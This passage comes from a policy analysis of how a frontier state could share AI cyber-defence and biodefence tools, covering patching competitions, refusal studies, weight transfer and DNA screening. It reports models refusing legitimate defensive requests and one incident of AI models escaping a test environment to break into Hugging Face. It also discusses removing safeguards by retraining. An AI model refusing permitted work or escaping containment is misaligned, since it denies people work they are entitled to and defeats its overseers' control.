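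The first four tasks start from something the defender already has, such as its own logs or a malicious program it has captured. Rewriting a program can remove a whole class of memory errors without locating any of them, and defenders can use ordinary tests to check that the new program behaves like the old one.

The last three tasks depend on one another. A model that finds the missing length check in the pump program has also found how an attacker could get in, and it needs the over-long message both to prove the flaw exists and to test its patch. The program's ordinary tests can't replace that message, because the pumps worked normally despite the flaw and the program passed those tests even before the patch.

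### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of this kind of work was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for flaws and patching them without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, and wrote most of them by hand, modelled on older ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. A correct patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed by making the program crash or misbehave earned up to two.

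According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of all the flaws, or 80% of those they found). The average patch took 45 minutes. DARPA first gave the total number of flaws as 70, and several papers still use the lower percentages based on that figure.

These are the combined results of seven systems, and many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the competition with its organisers and members of several teams, and found that standard automated testing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 25 by their count, and patched 12 of them.

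*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes the winning system, which found 43 planted flaws by itself. Some of its modules run a program on many altered inputs, a method called fuzzing, while language models write inputs that random changes would be unlikely to produce. When an input causes a crash, a manager program runs it again to confirm the result, discards duplicates and passes the input to the patching module as proof of the flaw. Several AI agents in that module propose fixes, and the system tests each patched version with the same input.

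ATLANTIS could also write patches without a proof, but Team Atlanta, which built it, decided not to use that ability in the final. Two of the teams that did attempt such patches had much lower accuracy:

| Team | Planted flaws found | Attempted patches without a proof | Submitted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | No | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | No | 79.2% |
| Theori | 34 | Yes | 31.7% |
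| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | Yes | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 28 | No | 100% |

Proofs were less decisive than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of wrong submissions on one or two challenges, which probably happened because the systems generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Theori also produced three correct patches without any proof. These are probably the three that Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts among 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs. A model can therefore sometimes fix a flaw by reading the code, but without a proof the code's owner has less reason to trust the fix.

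Even a proof is a weak test of whether a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave proofs to two patching agents, one of them Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code, and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds but did not fix its cause. Another made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

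The ways to make patches more reliable mostly involve more attacking. A system can try several proofs against each patch, or fuzz the patched program to look for another way in. Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes per patch, which may help explain its perfect record, although it also filtered its patches strictly and may have worked on easier flaws. If this is right, a developer who wants more reliable patches needs a model that is better at attacking.

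It might still be possible to build a model that can crash a program but not take control of it. A crash is often enough to test a patch, and in Anthropic's Windows tests Claude Opus 4.8 could cause crashes but never gained full control. The stronger Mythos Preview could do both, and nobody has shown how to limit a strong model to causing crashes. Such a limit would also give a waterworks little protection, because an attacker may only want to crash the pump controllers.

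### Keeping the skill out of the weights

A developer could leave exploits and hacking manuals out of the training data, as some have done with dangerous biological material. The model would be less able to turn a crash into control of a machine, but it would also be worse at recognising malicious programs and judging which flaws are urgent. Ordinary code would still give it a lot of information about flaws, since every security fix in a public project records a mistake and its correction. Someone who holds the weights could train the model on published exploits, or just include one in a request.

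A developer can also try to remove a skill without retraining from scratch, by training the finished model to do badly at attack tasks while keeping its other abilities. This is difficult for flaw-finding because the model must be able to build the over-long message that triggers the flaw to check its patch, and that ability is a dangerous part of the skill. Removal makes more sense for later stages of an attack, such as hiding from defenders or moving between machines, because patching doesn't require those skills, though defenders who test their networks with mock attacks would lose help with those stages. A recipient with the weights could train the skill back in, so the protection would probably be temporary.

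Training a small model on one narrow task is a more durable safeguard, because the weights contain little else to recover. An alert sorter trained only on activity logs can't write an exploit, whatever its holder asks. But defenders then need a separate tool for each task, and a narrow tool may fail when an attack looks unfamiliar. The patching module in ATLANTIS included one specialised model, trained to pick out the code that matters for a fix. That model would be fairly safe to share, but it was useful only alongside general models that did the rest of the work.

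For patching, specialisation has so far meant adding special instructions and tools to a general model. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three such designs with Claude Code on 19 Java flaws from the competition. Claude Code fixed 16 and the best specialised design fixed 13, though the specialised designs were faster and used less model time. A difference of three flaws out of 19 is weak evidence, and the two systems ran on different models. Xu and colleagues also judged the patches using a proof and ordinary tests, so experts might have rejected some that passed. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect a narrower patcher to be better.

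### What refusals cost defenders

The usual approach leaves the skill in the model and relies on refusals and classifiers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often this blocks legitimate work. They collected 2,390 single-request conversations from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was defensive. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

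The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening systems, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and none for analysing logs. Hardening needs little attack skill, so refusing to help with it hindered the defenders a lot and can have protected very few people.

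The models refused more often when a request said the work was authorised, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for other requests. Harder requests might have been more likely to include such a statement, so Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the refused requests without it, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them.

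The 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation is the study's most striking figure but also its least reliable, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. The study also counts vague answers as refusals and uses automatic text matching to detect them. Its main limitation is that it includes no requests from attackers, so it can show how refusals hindered defenders in 2024 but not what harm they prevented. Refusals still hinder defenders, as the extra false alarms from Fable 5's new classifier show.

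A CERT would naturally identify itself in a request, but an attacker can make the same claim. The vetted-access tiers avoid this problem because the provider checks the CERT's identity in advance.

Providers could also rely less on what users say about themselves. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the security company Irregular, describes two requests that each asked for the same actions, which were to search a cloud system for passwords and delete its activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and answered the other because the stated purpose differed. Irregular proposes rating the technical content of each request by how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps a defender and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

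Under Irregular's strictest example, a model answers only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. A request for the over-long message might well fail that test, even though the CERT needs the message. A looser rule would allow the same request from anyone. Irregular acknowledges that strict rules would block many useful requests, and that rating requests one at a time misses an attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

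None of these protections is reliable once the recipient has the weights, because the recipient can train the model not to refuse and run it without a separate classifier. Attackers may not need to remove protections at all. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argues that they can already choose models with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while defenders put up with refusals from the leading hosted models. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in fewer refusals, but its point that attackers can choose less restricted models is sound. Refusals help most when the model that refuses is much more capable than the alternatives.

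### A service that returns only patches

A provider can leave a model able to attack but hide its most dangerous output from users. The CERT would upload the pump program to a hosted service and receive a patch and a test report, without ever seeing the over-long message or prompting the model directly. Google DeepMind's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark, which Xu and colleagues name as leading patching systems, show that developers are interested in products centred on repair.

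This would stop a user from getting a ready-made exploit, or from working with the model step by step to turn a crash into control of the program. But a hostile agency could still upload a neighbour's pump software and work back from the patch to an exploit, so the provider would still need some evidence that the CERT is responsible for the program.

For widely used software, the service could send the patch to the software's maker and give the CERT a copy only when the maker releases it. An intelligence agency that submitted a popular router's software would then help fix every such router and gain no private knowledge of the flaw. For a CERT with good intentions, the main drawback would be delay, which could last weeks if the maker is busy. Nobody else maintains the local contractor's program, so that patch would have to go straight to the waterworks or the contractor.

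This protection would make it harder for the CERT to check the work. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits got 16% to 21% of their submitted patches wrong, and a bad patch can stop a pump just as an attack can. The service could run extra tests on a copy of the waterworks' equipment, but the CERT would have to trust the service's report of the results. The service could instead release the proof after every affected machine has the patch, which is feasible for one city's pumps but not for software with millions of users.

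The restriction works only while someone other than the recipient runs the service. A recipient with the complete system could remove the patching step and keep the proofs. This is already possible with the competition's systems, because DARPA required the finalists to publish them as open-source software. Anyone with access to suitable models can study or alter ATLANTIS, so a frontier state that withheld a similar system would mainly be withholding the stronger model inside it.

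### Whether the same skill favours defenders

Many people in the field think the skill cannot be split into defense and attack, so they try to control who can use it. The differential access that Ee and colleagues propose, and the vetted tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic, follow from this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that tools for detecting flaws may help malicious users exploit them. The competition supports this view for finding, proving and patching flaws, but its teams were trying to win points, and none tried to build a patcher that was bad at attacking.

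Others think that the tasks differ enough for narrow tools to be mostly defensive. Irregular's scheme lends this view some support, since it is based on the assumption that one can compare a request's value to an attacker with its value to a defender. The view is convincing for alert sorting and hardening, but less so for code rewriting by a general model, because a model that programs well enough to replace a water system's software can presumably do much else.

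A third position is that attack and defense rely on the same skill, but defenders will probably gain more from it over time. Software has a limited number of flaws, every fix removes one for good, and owners can search their code before anyone else sees it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites a related argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix the code.

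Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe stated a more general version of this position in 2019. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), further investment in cyber conflict tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has a fixed number of equally serious flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find a share p of them. The attacker can use the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, which make up p(1 − p) of the total. The last column assumes that a quarter of the machines never get the patches, so on those machines the attacker can use every flaw he finds.

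| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if every machine gets the patches | Usable on average if a quarter never do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 1% | 25% |

With perfect patching, better search tools help attackers at first, but further improvement keeps them out almost entirely. If a quarter of machines stay unpatched, most of that later benefit is lost. The calculation also leaves out the new flaws that come with each new version of the software. The software's owner has a valuable head start in finding these, because it can run the model on each change before releasing it. Two thirds of the competition's scored challenges involved searching for flaws in a recent change.

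The argument also assumes that both sides have the tools. If an attacker finds 90% of the flaws and a state without a strong model finds 10%, the attacker can use 81% of all flaws even if the state patches everything it finds. That is a good reason to give some form of access to a state that forgoes frontier development, but its neighbours would be in the same weak position if it turned the tool on them. The long-run case for defence therefore supports sharing flaw-finding widely more than giving it to one favoured partner.

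*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, and that some, such as missiles, are likely to favour offence. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about its character. He then considered how AI might change each one and identified 44 likely effects, but found no single answer about which side gains.

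Several of the arguments apply to the waterworks. Its engineers can monitor their own network and decide how to arrange it, and an attacker has to get past every layer of defence. But the attacker chooses when to strike, needs only one success and can tolerate a tool that often fails, while the engineers need patches that work every time. Lohn calls his judgements preliminary, and he reached them by reasoning about the literature, without new measurements. They are more useful for identifying what a state could change, such as slow patching, than for forecasting.

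### Which tools a frontier state could give away

A frontier state could share narrow tools for sorting alerts and hardening settings with little spillover into offensive use, even if the recipient keeps the weights. Tools that write detection signatures are somewhat riskier because attackers can use them to practise avoiding detection, but attackers can already test their programs against commercial security products. A tool that only translates code into a safer language could also be shared this way, provided that the developer can make it good enough without starting from a strong general model, which nobody in the competition tested.

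The evidence doesn't support treating a strong tool for finding or proving flaws as defensive. The same is true of a strong patching tool, because it usually can also find and prove flaws. If a frontier state wants little spillover from this work, it has to share the results rather than the tools, by sending patches to the makers of common software and releasing proofs only once the fixes are in place.

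The contractor's pump program doesn't fit this arrangement well, because no foreign company will examine it without being asked. The narrowest help that would cover the program is probably a hosted service that accepts it and returns only a patch. The frontier state would have to accept that such a service reveals some flaws to its users, and the waterworks would have to install a fix without seeing the attack it stops.

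## Handing over the model itself

If the CERT held the weights of a strong model, the waterworks' engineers could see the over-long message and test the patch against as many variants as they liked. Nobody abroad would learn that the pumps had a flaw, and no provider could refuse the request or end the service. But the recipient could also retrain the model for attack, pass on copies or have it stolen, and the frontier state could never take the model back.

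### What the recipient gains

Governments already run foreign models in private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it sent no requests to Z.ai, so the company could not see the questions. A CERT could use a downloaded model to examine the pump software just as privately, though it would need its own building and chips to ensure that a cloud company could not cut it off.

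The recipient can also adapt the model with little compute. Suppose the CERT trains GLM-5.2 further on 10 million tokens of pump manuals and fault reports in its own language. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each weight in use, and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its weights at a time, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The training would take 6 × 40 billion × 10 million, or 2.4 × 10^18 operations. MIRI's draft treaty requires inspectors' approval only above 10^22 operations, about 4,000 times as many.

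Retraining the model for attack could take just as little computing power, so inspectors who measure it would notice neither. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) warned that controls on large computing facilities may miss small and open-weight models, which people can alter and train with much less equipment.

A provider also can't change or withdraw a model that the recipient already holds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, counts this among the benefits of open weights (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The CERT would not need a monthly test to check whether somebody had quietly weakened the model.

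A defender can start using a downloaded model without applying to anyone, which can matter in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The incident doesn't show that GLM-5.2 worked better than a hosted model would have.

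### What the provider gives up

A provider that hands over the weights can no longer watch for misuse, block users or improve its safeguards. The recipient can also train away the model's refusals.

A recipient can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a CERT might do this when it only wanted to teach the model its own language. The paper also notes that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for people who lack the skill.

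A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw a model that others have downloaded or force them to install a correction. If a frontier state gave ten other states a model and then found that the model wrote faulty patches, it could only warn them and offer a replacement.

The recipient also takes a risk, because a hostile supplier could have trained the model to overlook certain flaws, and inspecting the weights doesn't show how the model will behave in every situation. With the weights, the CERT can at least test for this as often as it likes without the supplier knowing. If the model is public and widely used, many outsiders are also testing the same copy.

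### Four kinds of transfer

GLM-5.2's weights are public, and its licence allows commercial and private use. Other developers attach conditions. TechInformed reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, though this doesn't apply to internal use.

A licensed copy goes to a named recipient under a contract. The French company Mistral, for instance, has offered business customers copies of Mistral Medium 3 to run on their own machines, although it doesn't publish the weights. A contract can forbid copying and retraining, but the provider may never learn of a breach. Suing a foreign government would be difficult, so the provider's main sanction is to stop sending new versions.

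A sealed copy of the model runs on the recipient's premises, but the recipient can't read the weights. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini models on servers that customers can keep in their own buildings, disconnected from the internet, with encryption protecting the weights while the chips use them. A sealed copy would keep the pump software in the country without giving the CERT a model it could retrain at will.

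It is hard to make the seal strong enough for this purpose. A government that owns the building can spend years trying to break into the machine, and researchers have already extracted secret keys from some protected processors with cheap equipment. Tse and colleagues describe a promising approach in which the weights run only after an authorised decryption step, but they say it has not yet been demonstrated at frontier scale.

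The provider could also transfer a smaller model made for defensive tasks. Cisco's Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, comes close to this. Attackers can also use such models to search code, so a model that only sorts alerts would be safer to transfer.

| Kind of transfer | Who can read the weights | Who controls updates | What the recipient has after a quarrel |
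|---|---|---|---|
| Public open weights | Anyone | The developer chooses what to publish, and each user chooses what to install | Everything it has downloaded |
| Licensed copy | The recipient | The provider can withhold a new version, and the recipient can decline it | A working copy, perhaps without the legal right to use it |
| Sealed copy | Only the provider | The provider, unless the contract lets the recipient delay an update | A copy that works until any built-in lock expires |
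| Small defensive model | Anyone who receives it unsealed | The developer, though the recipient may be able to retrain it alone | A working tool for a few tasks |

A sealed copy of the model that stops working unless the provider renews it every month gives the recipient little more protection from a cutoff than a hosted service. If the copy needs renewal only every five years, the recipient is much safer, but the provider could have to tolerate misuse for up to five years. Putting the renewal key in escrow, or splitting it among several states, would be a compromise.

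### Two servers and five engineers

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. CAISI ran it at one byte per weight, as Z.ai seems to, so the weights alone need 753 gigabytes of chip memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes. Six would hold the weights but leave little room for the text the model is processing. A standard server with eight has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 375 for that text. The CERT would want a second server so that the model stays available when one breaks down or engineers are installing a new version.

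Suppose the two servers cost $400,000 each and last four years, which comes to $200,000 a year for the pair. A server of this type draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. Two of them at full load, with 30% more for cooling, use about 232,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $35,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $235,000 a year before staff. Keeping one engineer on duty day and night takes about five people, who may well cost more than the machines.

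Hosted access to the same model is cheaper for light use. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. The $235,000 would pay for about 5,100 such runs, or 14 a day for a year. A CERT that needs fewer runs would be paying extra for privacy and protection against a cutoff. That could still be worth it if the alternative is sending the pump software to a company in Beijing.

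The cost of running a model rises quickly with its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 20 H200s, so one copy would need three connected H200 servers. The best free model might be too expensive for a small state to run.

The engineers also have to confirm that the model works properly. CAISI did this by reproducing two of Z.ai's published test results, and a CERT could do the same whenever it changed the chips or the serving software. Sixteen chips that can serve the model can also retrain it, which would be a problem for inspectors. By MIRI's estimate for the similar H100, the chips could reach the draft treaty's approval threshold in about a week.

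### Guarding the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to withstand their highest-priority ones.

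A serious programme to protect a model's weights starts by keeping every copy on a few closely watched machines, reducing the number of people with access, checking for insider threats and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. To prevent theft by the strongest states, RAND adds isolated networks, hardware that returns the model's outputs but never releases the weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

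A limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Suppose the only line out of the building carries one megabit per second. Copying GLM-5.2's 753 gigabytes would take 70 days, even if the thief used the whole line. A model that writes 100 tokens a second sends each engineer only about 3,000 bits a second, so the same line could serve about 300 engineers at once. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the other measures are still necessary.

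RAND concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would require much more investment. A small state's CERT is unlikely to reach RAND's security level 4 or 5 alone. If a frontier state required either level, it might have to send its own guards, engineers and inspectors, and the recipient would lose some of the independence it wanted from the transfer. If anyone can download the model, the recipient doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it still has to stop intruders from altering its copy or reading the requests it sends to the model.

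### How soon a transferred model falls behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how fast a transferred model loses its advantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a general index. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average from January to late May 2026, or 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months.

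AISI measured cyber skills separately in July 2026 by testing two Chinese open-weight models. It used 70 short tasks, such as building an exploit, and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Test | Open-weight model | Roughly how far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
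| Short tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek did worse on the simulated network than the headline range suggests, scoring below a model that was seven months older and not among the leaders. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so that row doesn't prove that the gap has widened again since July.

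These measures also depend on how the testers set up the models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that Epoch and CAISI use simple, standardised tools, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models. AISI's simulated network had no defenders. None of these results apply to biological models.

Without frequent updates, a transferred model soon gives the recipient state nothing better than it could download for free. Suppose free models trail the frontier by a steady six months, so that a transferred model is better than them until it is six months old. If the frontier state sends its newest model once a year, and licensing and testing take two months, the recipient is ahead for only four months in every twelve. If the frontier state sends one every three months with the same delay, the recipient's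 model is always between two and five months old, and stays ahead.

Ageing also reduces the danger from theft. Someone who steals a model in its first month may gain an ability that the public won't have for another five months, while someone who steals it in the seventh month gains almost nothing. It is therefore hard to find a model that is both useful and safe to transfer, because a model is most useful to the recipient when it would also be most useful to a thief.

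### What a state can download for nothing

A state can get an open-weight model without promising to forgo anything. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have improved enough to make the dispute over who should have Anthropic's restricted models moot.

That claim was too strong when he wrote it in June. When CAISI tested models on building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3, which came out in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but never managed to run its own commands in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so in 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model that is a few months behind may therefore be able to find flaws but not to take over a machine.

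By October, his argument had become more convincing. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but not yet released to users. The victim would have to click only once. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, the restricted Mythos Preview had done far better than the company's public models.

The supply of free models depends on companies that can stop publishing them. In August, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A company might keep a future model closed. The leading open developers are Chinese, so Beijing could also restrict releases, as Washington did in June. A state could keep using the last model it downloaded, but that model would fall further behind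 attackers' models every month.

Others will soon match any model that a frontier state hands over, so if the state wants something in return, it has to offer more than the model's weights. It could promise regular updates under a long-term agreement, or provide chips and engineers that the recipient could use with any model.

### The case for release and the case against

ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that defenders should build on open models because the closed models best able to stop an AI attack are unreleased or need advance approval. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company's business depends on open models, but his claim is plausible for defences that work automatically.

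Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, calls this overstated and thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way an extortion gang can. The slow patching in European and corporate networks supports his argument. AISI likewise calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once developers publish a model with strong cyber skills, though it recognises the benefits of privacy and local control.

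In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues try to set a rule for deciding. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh its added risks, and for the warning that small risks from many releases can add up.

A developer should judge a release by where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. The developer should assess what well-resourced attackers could make the model do after retraining it, and should hold an open model to a stricter limit than a hosted one. It should also compare the model with what people can already get. If the added risk is low, the developer can publish the weights. If the risk is moderate, it should release the model in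 stages or only to approved users. If the risk is unacceptable, it should wait.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, others then got hosted access, and the weights came last. The order was sensible, but many organisations take longer than the two-week delay to install a patch.

The framework gives no numbers for combining its four considerations, so two governments could apply it to the same model and disagree. How much harm a society can absorb is especially uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of measures to strengthen society's defences against AI. So nobody can be confident that giving defenders the weights will help them faster than it helps attackers.

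Tse and colleagues also tie the limit to how resilient the receiving society is. That is too narrow for a transfer between states, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. A restraining state with well-protected networks might withstand a leak, while a neighbour whose waterworks still run the old pump software would not.

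## Biological defences shared as results, services or models

Once engineers have tested a patch for the pump software, the contractor can send it to every waterworks in one night. A vaccine takes far longer to reach people because doctors have to test it on volunteers, a factory has to make every dose, and a nurse has to inject each person. The disease keeps spreading in the meantime, and nobody can withdraw a pathogen (a germ that causes disease) the way engineers can disconnect an attacked network and restore it from backups.

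A state that forgoes frontier development therefore gets less protection from a biological design than from a software patch, unless it can also get doses made from that design. It may gain more from tools that keep dangerous material away from attackers.

### From a design file to an injection

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches the restraining state. A laboratory in the frontier state uses a model to design a vaccine and sends the design file to the restraining state's public-health institute the same day. The file is a defensive output, like a software patch, but the institute still has much work to do before anyone is protected.

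| Step | What the recipient needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in cells and animals | Laboratories and trained staff | Nobody knows whether the design works |
| First batches | A plant that meets the standards for human medicines | There is nothing to give to volunteers |
| Trials in people | Doctors, volunteers and often an ongoing outbreak | The state waits for another country's trial |
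| Approval | A regulator that can judge the results | The state relies on a foreign regulator |
| Mass production | Factories, raw materials and vials | The state joins a queue for doses |
| Delivery | Cold storage, transport and nurses | Doses expire in a warehouse |

Antibody treatments follow much the same path and are usually expensive because manufacturers make them in living cells grown in large tanks. Diagnostic tests are the biological designs most like a software patch. They can be ready sooner because laboratories can check them against stored patient samples, and many hospitals already own machines that can run them.

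Design took up very little of the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after publication, so instant design would have saved only two days. Moderna was fast partly because researchers had already spent years on related viruses. AI could save more time against a pathogen that nobody has prepared for, or by picking designs less likely to fail in trials.

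Computing power can't replace clinical trials. If 3,000 volunteers take a vaccine and none has a particular serious reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that the reaction affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. To rule out a reaction ten times rarer, they need ten times as many volunteers.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants a vaccine to be ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of a pandemic threat being discovered. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days. ThePrint describes AI tools as essential to this 100 Days Mission, but warns that poorer countries could fall behind without the infrastructure and skilled staff to use them. The mission depends heavily on preparation before an outbreak, including prototype vaccines for families of viruses and trial sites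 on standby. A state that forgoes frontier development could ask to take part in those preparations, which would probably help it more than a promise of vaccine designs later.

SKYCovione, a South Korean Covid-19 vaccine, went through every step from design to approval. Researchers at the University of Washington designed its protein particles on a computer, using software older than today's AI models, and offered the technology royalty-free during the pandemic. The company SK bioscience had the factory, and CEPI provided some of the funding. After a late-stage trial in about 4,000 adults, South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, almost two and a half years after the virus's genome was published.

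Countermeasures designed with newer AI have a shorter record. The American company Generate Biomedicines had an AI-optimised antibody against the Covid-19 virus in its first human trial by September 2023. Such trials mainly test safety and don't show whether a treatment protects people.

A state without vaccine factories also depends on countries that may keep the doses for themselves. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, and India largely halted its vaccine exports for months during an outbreak at home. An agreement could reserve a share of production for restraining states, preferably from factories in more than one country. Helping a group of these states build a shared factory would take longer but leave them less exposed to export restrictions.

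A vaccine design reveals which part of the pathogen the vaccine targets. Scientists have often published that already, and it doesn't tell anyone how to make the pathogen. A software patch is more useful to an attacker, who may turn it into an exploit within hours, while misusing knowledge about a vaccine would take a laboratory, skilled staff and much more time. The main exception is a state with a weapons programme, which might look for threats that a country's vaccines and tests don't cover. A frontier state could therefore publish most countermeasure designs, but it should be more careful with a full list of a partner's stockpile.

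### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews the matches. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. The United Kingdom, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on systematic screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

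A frontier state has a selfish reason to share screening tools. An outbreak that began with DNA from a foreign company that doesn't screen its orders could reach the frontier state's population, so that state gains whenever another company starts to screen, even in a country that has promised nothing about AI. This makes the tools easy to give away but gives them little bargaining value, since a state can expect to get them whether or not it forgoes frontier development.

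SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers free screening of DNA orders as a hosted service. The DNA company's computer turns the order into codes with help from several servers, each holding only part of a secret key. SecureDNA then looks for those codes in a database of hazards that has been encoded the same way. This keeps the order hidden from SecureDNA and the list of hazards hidden from the company.

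The Common Mechanism, by contrast, runs on the DNA company's own systems, sends its developer no data and is free, according to Longterm Wiki. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit foundation in Geneva, developed it as what MATS, a research training programme, calls an open-source baseline for screening.

| | SecureDNA | Common Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
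| Who runs the check | SecureDNA's servers, together with software at the DNA company | The DNA company |
| What the supplier learns about orders | Very little, because of the encryption | Nothing |
| Who controls updates | SecureDNA changes the database for everyone at once | IBBIS publishes updates and each user installs them |
| What remains after a cutoff | No screening until the service returns | The last installed version |

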